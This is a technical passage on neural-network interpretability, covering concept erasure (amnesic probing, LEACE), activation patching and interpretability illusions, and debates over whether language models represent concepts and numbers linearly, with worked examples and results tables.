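A more direct test is to remove the property from the activations and check whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT with an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear probe and then removes the probe's direction **w** from every activation:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

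The altered activations have no component along **w**, but another direction may still predict the property. The algorithm therefore trains a new probe on them, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats until a new probe's accuracy is at most one percentage point above that of always guessing the most common label. With several classes, each round removes one direction per class.

Changing an activation in any way can make the network less accurate, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they gave the network the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

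The table shows the results at BERT's last layer. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and before any removal it got 94% of words right.

| Property | Directions removed | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Words right, random removal | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to head | 738 | 11.4% | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 13.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
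| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 31.8% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 133 | 86.1% | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3% | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5% | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that probes can decode but the network doesn't use at this point. Probes found them far more often than guessing would, yet removing them slightly improved BERT's predictions. BERT may still use them in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted and removed the boundary information from those layers, phrase starts mattered most at layers 5 and 7, and phrase ends at layer 6.

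Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task. In the table, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word prediction is −0.09. But raw accuracy is a poor measure, because always guessing the most common label gets 86% of name types right. If we use the probe's gain over that guess instead, the rank correlation is 0.77. The drops also increase with the number of directions removed, without exception, so they may partly reflect how much of the representation was removed. Six properties are too few to establish whether accuracy and importance are correlated, and the phrase boundaries are much better evidence than the correlation.

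BERT correctly predicted 57% of hidden words. Removing part-of-speech information (12 tags) from its representations cut this to 33%, while removing random directions cut it only to 55%. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the" and "a", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. There are few determiners, so knowing that a word is a determiner is almost enough to identify it.

Erasure at one layer can also be incomplete. The researchers removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, and probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The projection removes what a linear probe can read, but later layers can turn what remains into a form that a linear probe can read again.

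### When can no linear probe succeed?

Repeated projection may need to remove hundreds of directions because a probe's direction usually differs from the one that separates the class averages. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes can learn nothing about a set of classes if and only if every class has the same average activation.

One half of the proof shows that if all the classes have the same average activation, a constant guess does at least as well as any linear probe. For a convex loss, such as the one logistic regression minimises, the average loss within a class is at least the loss on the average prediction for that class. A linear probe's average prediction is its prediction for the average activation. Since the classes share that average, always making this one prediction gives a loss no higher than the probe's.

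The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. With two classes, write **δ** for the difference between their averages, **μ** for the overall average and Σ for the covariance matrix of all the activations. The formula then simplifies to

h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · δ)] δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ

LEACE measures how far an activation lies along the covariance-corrected direction **w**, but moves it along **δ**. For the four activations from earlier, **δ** is (2, 1), **μ** is (2.5, 1.5) and **w** points along (8, 1). Subtracting **μ** from the first activation, (1, 2), gives (−1.5, 0.5), so its score is 8 × (−1.5) + 0.5 = −11.5. Since **w** · **δ** is 17, LEACE adds 11.5/17 of (2, 1) to the activation.

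| Class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| low | (1, 2) | (2.4, 2.7) |
| low | (2, 0) | (2.6, 0.3) |
| high | (3, 1) | (2.6, 0.8) |
| high | (4, 3) | (2.4, 2.2) |

Both classes now average (2.5, 1.5), so logistic regression would learn nothing from them.

The guarantee covers the loss that probes minimise in training, but not every score. Suppose one class has the values −1, −1 and 2, and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both average 0, so logistic regression gives the value no weight. But a threshold at 0 still classifies four of the six values correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which can reveal information even when the averages are equal. The guarantee also doesn't cover non-linear probes.

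### What better erasure changed

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran part of the BERT experiment with three erasure methods. Mean projection removes the difference between each class's average and the average of the other classes. The table gives the share of words BERT got right after each erasure and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions. Without erasure, BERT got 94.1% right.

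| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With repeated projection, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses those two properties. For grammatical relations, the algorithm ran 779 projections, although BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. When LEACE removed 41 directions instead, performance fell by 7 points rather than 85. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations at its last layer, but most of the loss under repeated projection came from the algorithm destroying other information.

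The choice of erasure method also affects where a property seems to matter. In *LEACE*'s test on BERT, with 18 part-of-speech tags, erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with repeated projection, which removed 360 dimensions, and at layer 11 with LEACE, which removed 17. Linear probes read part of speech best at earlier layers, so the layer with the best probe score isn't necessarily the one where erasing the property does the most damage.

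Because LEACE changes a network's representations so little, researchers can apply it at every layer, which stops later layers from making the property linearly readable again. *LEACE* reports erasing part of speech this way in seven language models. In the largest LLaMA model, the loss on predicting text rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.62. The paper calls this strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech.

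The Pythia results suggest that the erasure sometimes removed more than part of speech. In the largest Pythia model, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, but predicting each token from its overall frequency, without context, gives a loss of only 2.66. A model that was missing only part of speech should still benefit somewhat from context. The random control is also weak, because a random direction may carry much less of the variation in activations than the directions that separate nouns from verbs. Removing directions that carry equal variation would be a fairer comparison.

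### Erasing a concept can damage its neighbours

Even a careful attempt to erase a concept the network doesn't use can also remove something it does use. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely on other features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose the first entry of an activation holds what a classifier needs for its task and the second holds the concept. The classifier answers "yes" whenever the first entry is positive and ignores the second.

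| Activation | Concept present? | First entry before erasure | First entry after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | yes | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | no | −1 | 0 |
| (1, −3) | no | 1 | 2 |

The second entry separates the concept's two classes perfectly, but the gap between them is widest along (1, 1), so a probe that selects the direction with the widest gap selects (1, 1) instead. Removing that direction turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1) and (1, −3) into (2, −2). The classifier's output was "yes" for both inputs before the removal, and is now "no" for the first. The removal has made the classifier less accurate and made its outputs depend on a concept it didn't use before.

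Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use a concept, by keeping it constant in the training data. One classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, judged whether one sentence contradicts another. The concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody", which are more common in contradictions. Repeated projection reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the concept was correlated with the task labels in the data used for erasure. A researcher using amnesic probing would have taken that loss as evidence that the classifier used negation words.

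The usual controls may not catch this error. Removing random directions does little harm because they rarely coincide with the features the task needs. Restoring the concept's labels can also mislead. If the concept and the task's answer agree in 90% of examples, the network can reach 90% accuracy from the restored label alone.

LEACE avoids needless damage, but it still damages features correlated with the concept. It makes the class averages equal on every entry, so it also removes any difference between the classes in a task feature's average. In the table, the first entry averages 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and LEACE would remove that difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a successor, SPLINCE, that also blocks linear probes but preserves the covariance between the activations and the task's labels.

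### Swapping a value instead of erasing it

Instead of erasing a property, researchers can change its value and test whether the network behaves as predicted. The edits to Othello-GPT's board were tests like this. In a 2018 study that Belinkov reviews, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe that detects whether a subject is singular or plural to adjust a language model's activations. The adjustment had little effect on ordinary text, but it made the model more accurate on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement, which is good evidence that the model used the information the probe detected.

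In activation patching, which needs no probe, a researcher runs the network on one input, stores an activation, and inserts it while the network processes another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of storing an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the patched component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

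Replacing a whole activation changes everything it contains. To test one direction **v**, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces only the value along it:

h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Here h_A comes from the first input and h_B from the second. The direction **v** could come from a probe, but distributed alignment search learns it from the network's behaviour, adjusting **v** until swapping values along it changes the output as the researcher expects. A successful swap is then less surprising than with a probe's direction, because the method searched for a direction that would make the swap succeed.

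### A patch that opens a new pathway

A successful swap doesn't prove that the network normally uses the direction. We can see why by adding a third number to the opening example, so that the activation is (q, q, 0) and the output is the first number plus twice the third. The third number is always 0 in the data, so the network still outputs the first number and ignores the second.

If one place is at 50 degrees and another at 10, patching the first place's value along the direction (0, 1, 1), scaled to length 1, into the second place's activation changes that activation from (10, 10, 0) to (10, 30, 20). The output becomes 10 + 2 × 20 = 50. The patch has changed the output latitude as intended without changing the first entry, which is the one the network relies on. The second entry made the two places differ along the patched direction, and the third let the patch affect the output. This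 example is from Makelov and colleagues, with the entries reordered. They call the second entry disconnected, the third dormant and the result an interpretability illusion.

They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off just as John is giving something to someone, the model completes it with "Mary". Earlier research had shown that the model represents whether the repeated name came first or second. They replaced activations with those from a sentence that had the names in the opposite order, which should make "John" more likely. In the table, 100% means the model is equally likely to output either name, and higher values mean "John" is more likely. Both locations are in layer 8.

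| Activation replaced | Shift towards the other name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, all of it | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward network, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, all of it | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

One direction in the layer's feed-forward network seemed to carry much of the information about position. But replacing that network's whole activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for "Mary". The feed-forward network has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions, most of the patch's effect vanished, even though patching that part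 alone did nothing. The learned direction in the residual stream passed their further checks, and they argue that patches there are less prone to the illusion.

The same mechanism may explain why small changes to a layer's weights can make a model output a different fact even when the original fact doesn't seem to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway.

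In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that sensible explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and attribute the real examples to the way the directions were trained and evaluated. They have a point about the three-number network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its coordinates can make the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the quantity. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would have to mix separate parts of the model. Whether or not it is called an illusion, the contrast between −8% for the whole activation and 46.7% for one direction within it is also good reason for caution. A researcher who patches a direction should therefore also patch the whole component, and repeat the test without the part of the direction that no later part of the network reads.

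### Learning a new task

A network might also carry information that it doesn't use now but would rely on after further training. Belinkov describes two studies of this. Lovering and colleagues found that the easier a property was to extract, as measured by description length, the more consistent the model's predictions tended to be with it. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the weights of chosen layers with random ones before training a model on a new task. They found that the layers where probes scored high on a task were not always the ones that mattered for learning it.

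These findings are compatible because one compares properties and the other compares layers. How easily a probe can extract each of two properties may help predict which one a model will rely on, even if the layer where a probe scores best is a poor guide to where the model uses a property.

### What an activation pushes the output towards

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, estimates how an activation affects the output without being trained on labels. It starts from the derivatives of the final layer's activation with respect to an earlier layer's, which measure how much a small change in each earlier entry would change each final one. Averaging these over many texts and tokens gives a matrix J̄. Multiplying an activation **h** by J̄ translates it into the final layer's terms, and the model's own output weights W_U then turn the result into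 a probability for each word in the vocabulary:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U J̄ h)

In the opening example, the derivative of the output is 1 with respect to the first number and 0 with respect to the second. The lens would therefore leave out the copy that the network doesn't use, whereas a probe can't distinguish the two copies.

In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) asked whether the J-lens can predict where a probe will succeed. They studied two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while the models reasoned in writing about how to move through a grid to a goal. For each token, they added up the probabilities the J-lens gave to several hundred direction words, such as "left" and its translations, and called the logarithm of that sum loudness. To label a token for the probe, they cut the reasoning off at that token and made the model choose a move.

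Linear probes trained on random tokens identified the correct move out of four 75% of the time at the loudest tokens in GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 66% at random tokens. In Qwen the figures were 43% and 35%, and guessing would give 25%. The trend persisted when the researchers excluded direction words and the two tokens on either side of each, so the probes weren't just detecting a nearby word such as "left". It also held in GPT-OSS-20B when the label was the side of the grid the goal was on, a label that doesn't come from the model's own answer. Loudness for words about the grid's layout did not predict how well the direction probes worked.

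The lens was much worse at identifying the move itself. The move whose word it rated highest was correct 27% of the time in GPT-OSS-20B and 33% in Qwen. So at loud tokens the activation pushes the model towards mentioning directions, and a probe can often identify which direction the model would choose, but the lens usually can't.

One possible reason is that J̄ is an average. If a network had to output an Othello disc's colour, making the disc more "mine" would push the output towards "black" on Black's turns and "white" on White's. Averaged over a game, the two effects would cancel, and the lens would miss information that the network uses on every move. Alternatively, the models may not use what the probe reads at these tokens. Dimofte and colleagues make no causal claims. A direct test would be to edit the activations at the loudest tokens so that the probe reads "right" instead of "left",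 and see whether the agent moves right.

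## Does a good linear probe show that the representation is linear?

A good linear probe shows that the representation is linear by the loosest definition. As described earlier, Lee and colleagues count a quantity as linearly represented if some weighted sum of the activation predicts it closely enough, and a good linear probe is such a sum. But many researchers mean more than this by "linear". They may mean that the quantity has its own direction, or that the network treats movement along that direction as an increase or decrease in the same thing. A probe's score doesn't establish either of these.

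### Several hypotheses under one name

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 13 papers that first used the phrase in 2022 or 2023, and 447 in 2025. They adopt Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong version, in which networks represent all the features they use as directions, and a weak version, in which they represent some of them that way. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can reply that the counterexample isn't one of the features the network represents as directions.

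This is why Lee and colleagues require each claim to specify its model, layer, feature and dataset. For example, in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map could turn the activation for a country into the one for its capital, but no such map worked for companies and their chief executives. Merullo and colleagues compared many relations in 2025 and found linear maps mainly where the two terms often occur together in the training text.

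Park and colleagues (2024), whose work the survey also reviews, propose another division. They consider pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and distinguish three senses in which the concept could be linear.

| Sense | Claim |
|---|---|
| Subspace | The differences within all such pairs lie in one shared subspace, ideally a single direction |
| Measurement | A linear probe can read the concept |
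| Intervention | Adding a steering vector changes the concept |

A good linear probe directly supports only the measurement sense. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why the other senses don't follow automatically. A probe and a steering vector are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they respond differently to a change of coordinates. Suppose both are (1, 1), and someone stretches the first axis of activation space tenfold and adjusts the network so that its outputs stay the same. The steering vector must then become (10, 1) to have the same effect, while the probe must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. The two vectors were identical and are now 79 degrees apart. In general, if activations change from **h** to A**h**, a steering vector **v** becomes A**v** and a probe **w** becomes A⁻ᵀ**w**.

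At a language model's final layer, any invertible matrix A gives a change of this kind. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that applying A to every word's output vector and A⁻ᵀ to the activation leaves all the predicted probabilities the same. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable choice of coordinates, described by a "causal inner product", unites their three senses. The angle between a probe and a steering vector therefore means little until someone has justified the coordinates.

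Their proof covers only the final layer, where the output weights act directly on the activations. Linear probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem. Researchers who cite the theorem to justify a probe at layer 15 of 30 are applying it to a layer for which nobody has proved it.

### Why a wide random network is easy to read

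A linear probe can also succeed because a network computes so many functions of its input that some combination of them matches almost any smooth quantity. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) makes this precise by adapting a classical result about random features.

Suppose that each unit of a random network computes a function ψ_ω(x) of the input x, where ω stands for the unit's random weights. Under fairly general conditions, a smooth quantity z is a weighted average of such functions over all possible random draws:

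z(x) = E_ω[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)]

A network with d units supplies d draws. A probe that gives unit i the weight β(ωᵢ)/d then computes a sample average in place of the full one. Its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest value a unit can take and R limits the typical size of β. The error shrinks as d grows for the same reason that a larger opinion poll is more accurate. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that

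d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

units are enough for a linear probe to exist that predicts k quantities with a total squared error of at most ε, except with probability δ. If K and R are both 1, for instance, 1,000 units give a 90% chance that some probe predicts two quantities with a total squared error of at most 0.02.

The result guarantees that a good probe exists, but finding it may take a lot of labelled data. The result also applies only if the quantity is a smooth function of the input. An object's position in a picture usually is, but a place's latitude can only partly be predicted from the letters of its name, no matter how wide the network is. The argument is therefore a bigger concern for probes of vision models than for the latitude probe.

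Kutluozen and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they drew random pairs of numbers, turned each pair into 256 random waves, and passed the waves through a small network. With about 100 units in the network, a linear probe recovered both numbers equally well whether or not the network had been trained, with an R² close to 1.

### How much of the activation does the quantity explain?

To distinguish such networks from ones organised around the quantities, Kutluozen and colleagues define a linear world model. This is a network whose activations are mostly a linear function of the chosen quantities, with little variation left over. Their main test, reverse predictivity, turns the probe around and predicts the activation from the quantities:

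R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E[f(x)]‖²

Here f(x) is the activation, z(x) lists the quantities, and W and μ are the least-squares fit. Suppose an activation has 100 uncorrelated entries of equal variance and the first is latitude. A linear probe can read latitude perfectly, but latitude explains only 1% of the variance in the activation, so R²_rev is 0.01.

The test is so demanding that the network in this example fails it even though latitude has a direction entirely to itself, which most people would call a linear representation. The score also depends on scale. If we stretch the first entry tenfold, its variance becomes 100 and R²_rev rises to 100/199, or 0.50, while an unpenalised linear probe makes the same predictions as before. Reverse predictivity therefore measures how prominent a quantity is, which is useful to know but separate from whether the quantity is represented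 linearly.

In the simulation, with 1,024 units, R²_rev was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.79 for a network trained to report the two numbers, and above 0.99 for one also trained with a penalty on large weights. The probes' ordinary R² was 1.000 in all three cases. Kutluozen and colleagues had expected the untrained network's score to approach zero, and they attribute the difference to its finite width. A simpler explanation is that the two numbers already accounted for 25% of the variance in the waves the network received.

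They then built SVG-World, a set of 20,000 computer-drawn scenes, each with four people and two animals. Half of the scenes are in an underwater style and half in a Wild West style, but the same underlying numbers determine the layout in both. They probed DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, for the twelve coordinates that give the positions of the six figures.

| Measure | Trained DINOv3 | Random weights |
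|---|---|---|
| Positions predicted from activations (R²) | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Activation variance explained by positions (R²_rev) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Average share explained in the 32 largest components | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Correlation with true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The gap in the first row is partly due to the penalty, which was the same for both networks but lowered the random network's score more. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the random network scored 0.66.

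An R²_rev of 0.18 is easier to interpret when compared with the maximum possible value. Twelve numbers can explain no more variance than the top twelve principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. For the underwater scenes, those components explained 61% of the variance and the positions explained 21%, about a third of the maximum. For random weights, the positions explained a twentieth of the maximum.

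The third row gives the spectral concentration test, which rescales the largest components to equal variance and averages the share of each component's variance that the positions explain. Ideally the test uses as many components as there are quantities. Here it uses 32 components for 12 quantities, so the highest possible score is 12/32, or 0.375, and the score of 0.17 is nearly half of that. The information about position therefore lies largely among the prominent components, though it explains only 17% of their rescaled variance.

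In the last test, Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on one visual style and tested it on the other. They call style-invariance their strongest signal, because the gap between the trained and random networks was about 0.4 in both cases. But the trained network's correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65. Even after they rescaled the predictions to suit the new style, R² was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. Some of the directions carried over, but much of the probe's accuracy depended on the style.

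Results on other models and datasets make reverse predictivity harder to interpret. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model, the probe's R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while R²_rev fell from 0.257 to 0.169, presumably because larger models represent more things besides position. On two standard sets of simple images, probes did better on trained networks than on random ones, but the random networks had a higher R²_rev. The random networks' activations varied along only a few directions, so a few factors could explain much of the variance.

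Kutluozen and colleagues note that a low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen quantities, but not other kinds of structure. The variance-based tests underrate quantities that are rarely active, that lie along directions with little variance, or that the network represents faithfully along a curve. They don't expect general-purpose networks to pass, since it is useful for such networks to represent far more than the quantities on any one researcher's list. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. They do show that a probe can have an R² of 0.88 even when position is a modest part of the activation.

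### Encoding probes

A related method compares several features at once. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, call it an encoding probe. It uses ridge regression to predict activations from a full set of features, then removes one group of features, refits, and records how much the unexplained variance rises:

contribution of a group = (1 − R² without the group) − (1 − R² with all groups)

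They applied the encoding probe to wav2vec2, a speech model. Ordinary probes had identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but the two tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures can't show which accounts for more of the variation in the activations. Removing the speech sounds from the encoding probe's inputs raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker did.

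The contrast was sharper in a version of the model trained further to recognise speakers. In its top layers, ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds fairly well. But removing speech sounds from the encoding probe barely changed how much variance it explained, while removing the speaker left nearly all the variance unexplained. So a linear probe can succeed on a quantity that accounts for very little of the variance in the activations.

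The method also helps with confounds. In BERT, removing grammatical features raised the unexplained variance even when fixed word vectors stayed in the model, so grammar explained variance that those vectors did not. However, if two groups of features carry the same information, removing only one doesn't raise the unexplained variance, because the other still explains it, so Shen and colleagues also remove groups jointly. They warn that a group's contribution depends on how many features it contains and how detailed they are, and that the method doesn't show what the network uses.

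### Numbers: a line, digits or a helix

The shape of a language model's representation of numbers affects what the model can do. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a number's value from a model's activations. The predictions correlated highly with the true values but were rarely exact. The numbers from 1 to 2,000 have a standard deviation of 577, so even an R² of 0.99 would leave typical errors of about 58, too large for arithmetic.

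Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, suspected a different code because of the mistakes that Llama 3 8B made. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had got a single digit wrong. A model that stored values along a line would more often miss by one or two. They therefore trained a separate probe for each digit t, using two directions to place the digit on a circle:

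Ph ≈ (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The angle of the resulting point gives the digit. These probes got every digit of a held-out number right 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes that instead placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions were right less than 1% of the time.

Since P is a linear map, these are linear probes for two unusual named quantities, the cosine and sine of a digit. Suppose the activations place the ten digits evenly around a circle and contain nothing else. Logistic regression with one direction per digit would classify every digit correctly, because each digit scores highest along its own direction. Linear regression on the digit's value would reach an R² of only 0.63, because 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle but far apart in value. Neither linear probe's score would show that the digits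 lie on a circle.

Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama uses the digit code. They gave it sums such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle. This should change the digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. The model gave the exact intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. An edit based on a linear code for the whole value worked less than 1% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the model uses the circles, but the low rate of exact answers suggests they aren't its only source of information about the number.

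Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both a line and circles. They studied how three language models add numbers from 0 to 99, and fitted the activation for a number *a* with a generalised helix:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C maps these nine numbers into activation space. The circle with period 10 gives the units digit. The circle with period 100 is close to Levy and Geva's circle for the tens digit, since 37 lies 37% of the way round the period-100 circle and 30% of the way round theirs. The two accounts are therefore more compatible than they seem.

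A model that represents numbers as positions on a circle can add them by rotating. With a period of 10, the number 7 lies at 252 degrees and 5 at 180 degrees. The angles add up to 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. This addition needs products such as cos A · cos B, so it relies on the network's non-linear parts, even though a linear map can read each number's coordinates on the circle.

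To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number and patched in either the correct number's activation or an approximation to it. Patching in the full activation raised the model's score for the right answer, and the table shows what share of that increase each approximation achieved. The polynomial uses powers of *a* from 1 to 9.

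| Task | Nine principal components | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| Whole part of a ÷ 5 | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

A linear probe for magnitude should do well on these activations, because one of the helix's nine components is the number itself. But for addition, that component raised the share only from 82% to 86%. A researcher who used only the magnitude probe would find a real linear component but miss most of what the model uses to add. In the last three tasks, the helix did worse than nine principal components, so it probably isn't the whole representation either.

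### Circular weekdays and concentric codes

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. These are counterexamples to the strong hypothesis if it requires one direction per feature, since no single direction can capture the cyclic order of the days.

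Whether they are counterexamples to linearity depends partly on how linearity is defined. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper that popularised the hypothesis, argues that the hypothesis had conflated the idea that each feature has a single dimension with the idea that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second idea more important and breaks it into two conditions. The first is composition as addition, meaning a network represents two features together by adding their vectors. The second is intensity as scaling, meaning a stronger or more certain feature has a longer vector.

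A circular representation of the weekdays can meet both conditions. Each weekday would be a ray from the centre, with a longer vector for a more definite Monday, and the network could add that vector to the vectors for other features. On this definition, a probe that identifies Mondays has found a real ray from a continuous set, but it doesn't show that Tuesday's ray is next to Monday's.

Recurrent networks can learn a code that does not meet even this broader definition. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine symbols and then repeat them. The smallest networks stored the symbol at each position at a different size instead of in a different direction. A simplified version would store the digits 3, 7 and 2 as 3 + 0.7 + 0.02 = 3.72. Recovering the 7 requires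 first working out the 3 and subtracting it, which no weighted sum can do.

They tested this by trying to swap one symbol for another in the network's hidden state. The linear method gave each position its own subspace and replaced the contents of that subspace. The concentric method subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new symbol's vector, both scaled for the position. The table gives the share of sequences that the network repeated correctly, first without a swap and then with the swapped symbols in place.

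| Size of hidden state | No swap | Linear swap | Concentric swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 89% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

This refutes the strong hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks. It is weaker evidence about large language models, because the purely concentric code appeared only in networks with limited space, and networks with more space used a separate subspace for each position. In the 1,024-unit network both kinds of swap worked, so a successful intervention of one kind doesn't rule out the other description.

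### A linear code that a linear probe can't read

A representation can also be linear even when a linear probe fails. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where an activation is a sum of concept directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear map can recover the concepts. Under superposition, when a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, concepts can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible.

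Suppose, for example, that activations have two entries and that there are three concepts, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (2, 1), at most two of which are active at once.

| Active concepts | Activation | Is A active? |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | no |
| A | (1, 0) | yes |
| B | (0, 1) | no |
| C | (2, 1) | no |
| A and B | (1, 1) | yes |
| A and C | (3, 1) | yes |
| B and C | (2, 2) | no |

Every activation is an exact sum of concept directions, and no two rows share an activation, so a non-linear decoder can always recover whether A is active. But the activations for "A" and "A and B" have the same average, (1, 0.5), as those for "none" and "C". To classify all four correctly, a linear probe would have to score that average point both above and below its threshold, which is impossible.

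The failure may not show up in the data used to train and test the probe. Suppose those data contain only A, B, A with B, and B with C. A probe that subtracts twice the activation's second entry from the first, and detects A when the result is above −1.5, classifies all four correctly. If C then appears without B, the activation (2, 1) scores 0 and the probe wrongly detects A. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which a linear probe is perfect on familiar combinations of concepts but fails on new ones.

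They estimate that recovering a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once, takes about 920 dimensions with non-linear decoding and 20,000 with linear decoding. A typical activation has 4,096 entries, which falls between the two. The estimates come from formulas that give only the rate of growth, with the unknown constants set to 1, so the comparison with 4,096 is suggestive at best. The linear estimate is also for recovering every concept with one linear map, so a probe for a single prominent concept may still work well, as many do.

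A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a representation is non-linear, because the network may represent concepts as directions that are too crowded for a weighted sum to separate.

### One steering vector, four tasks

Even when a probe finds a direction, the network may not treat that direction linearly. Hewitt (2026) tested Olah's two conditions in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* using steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour.

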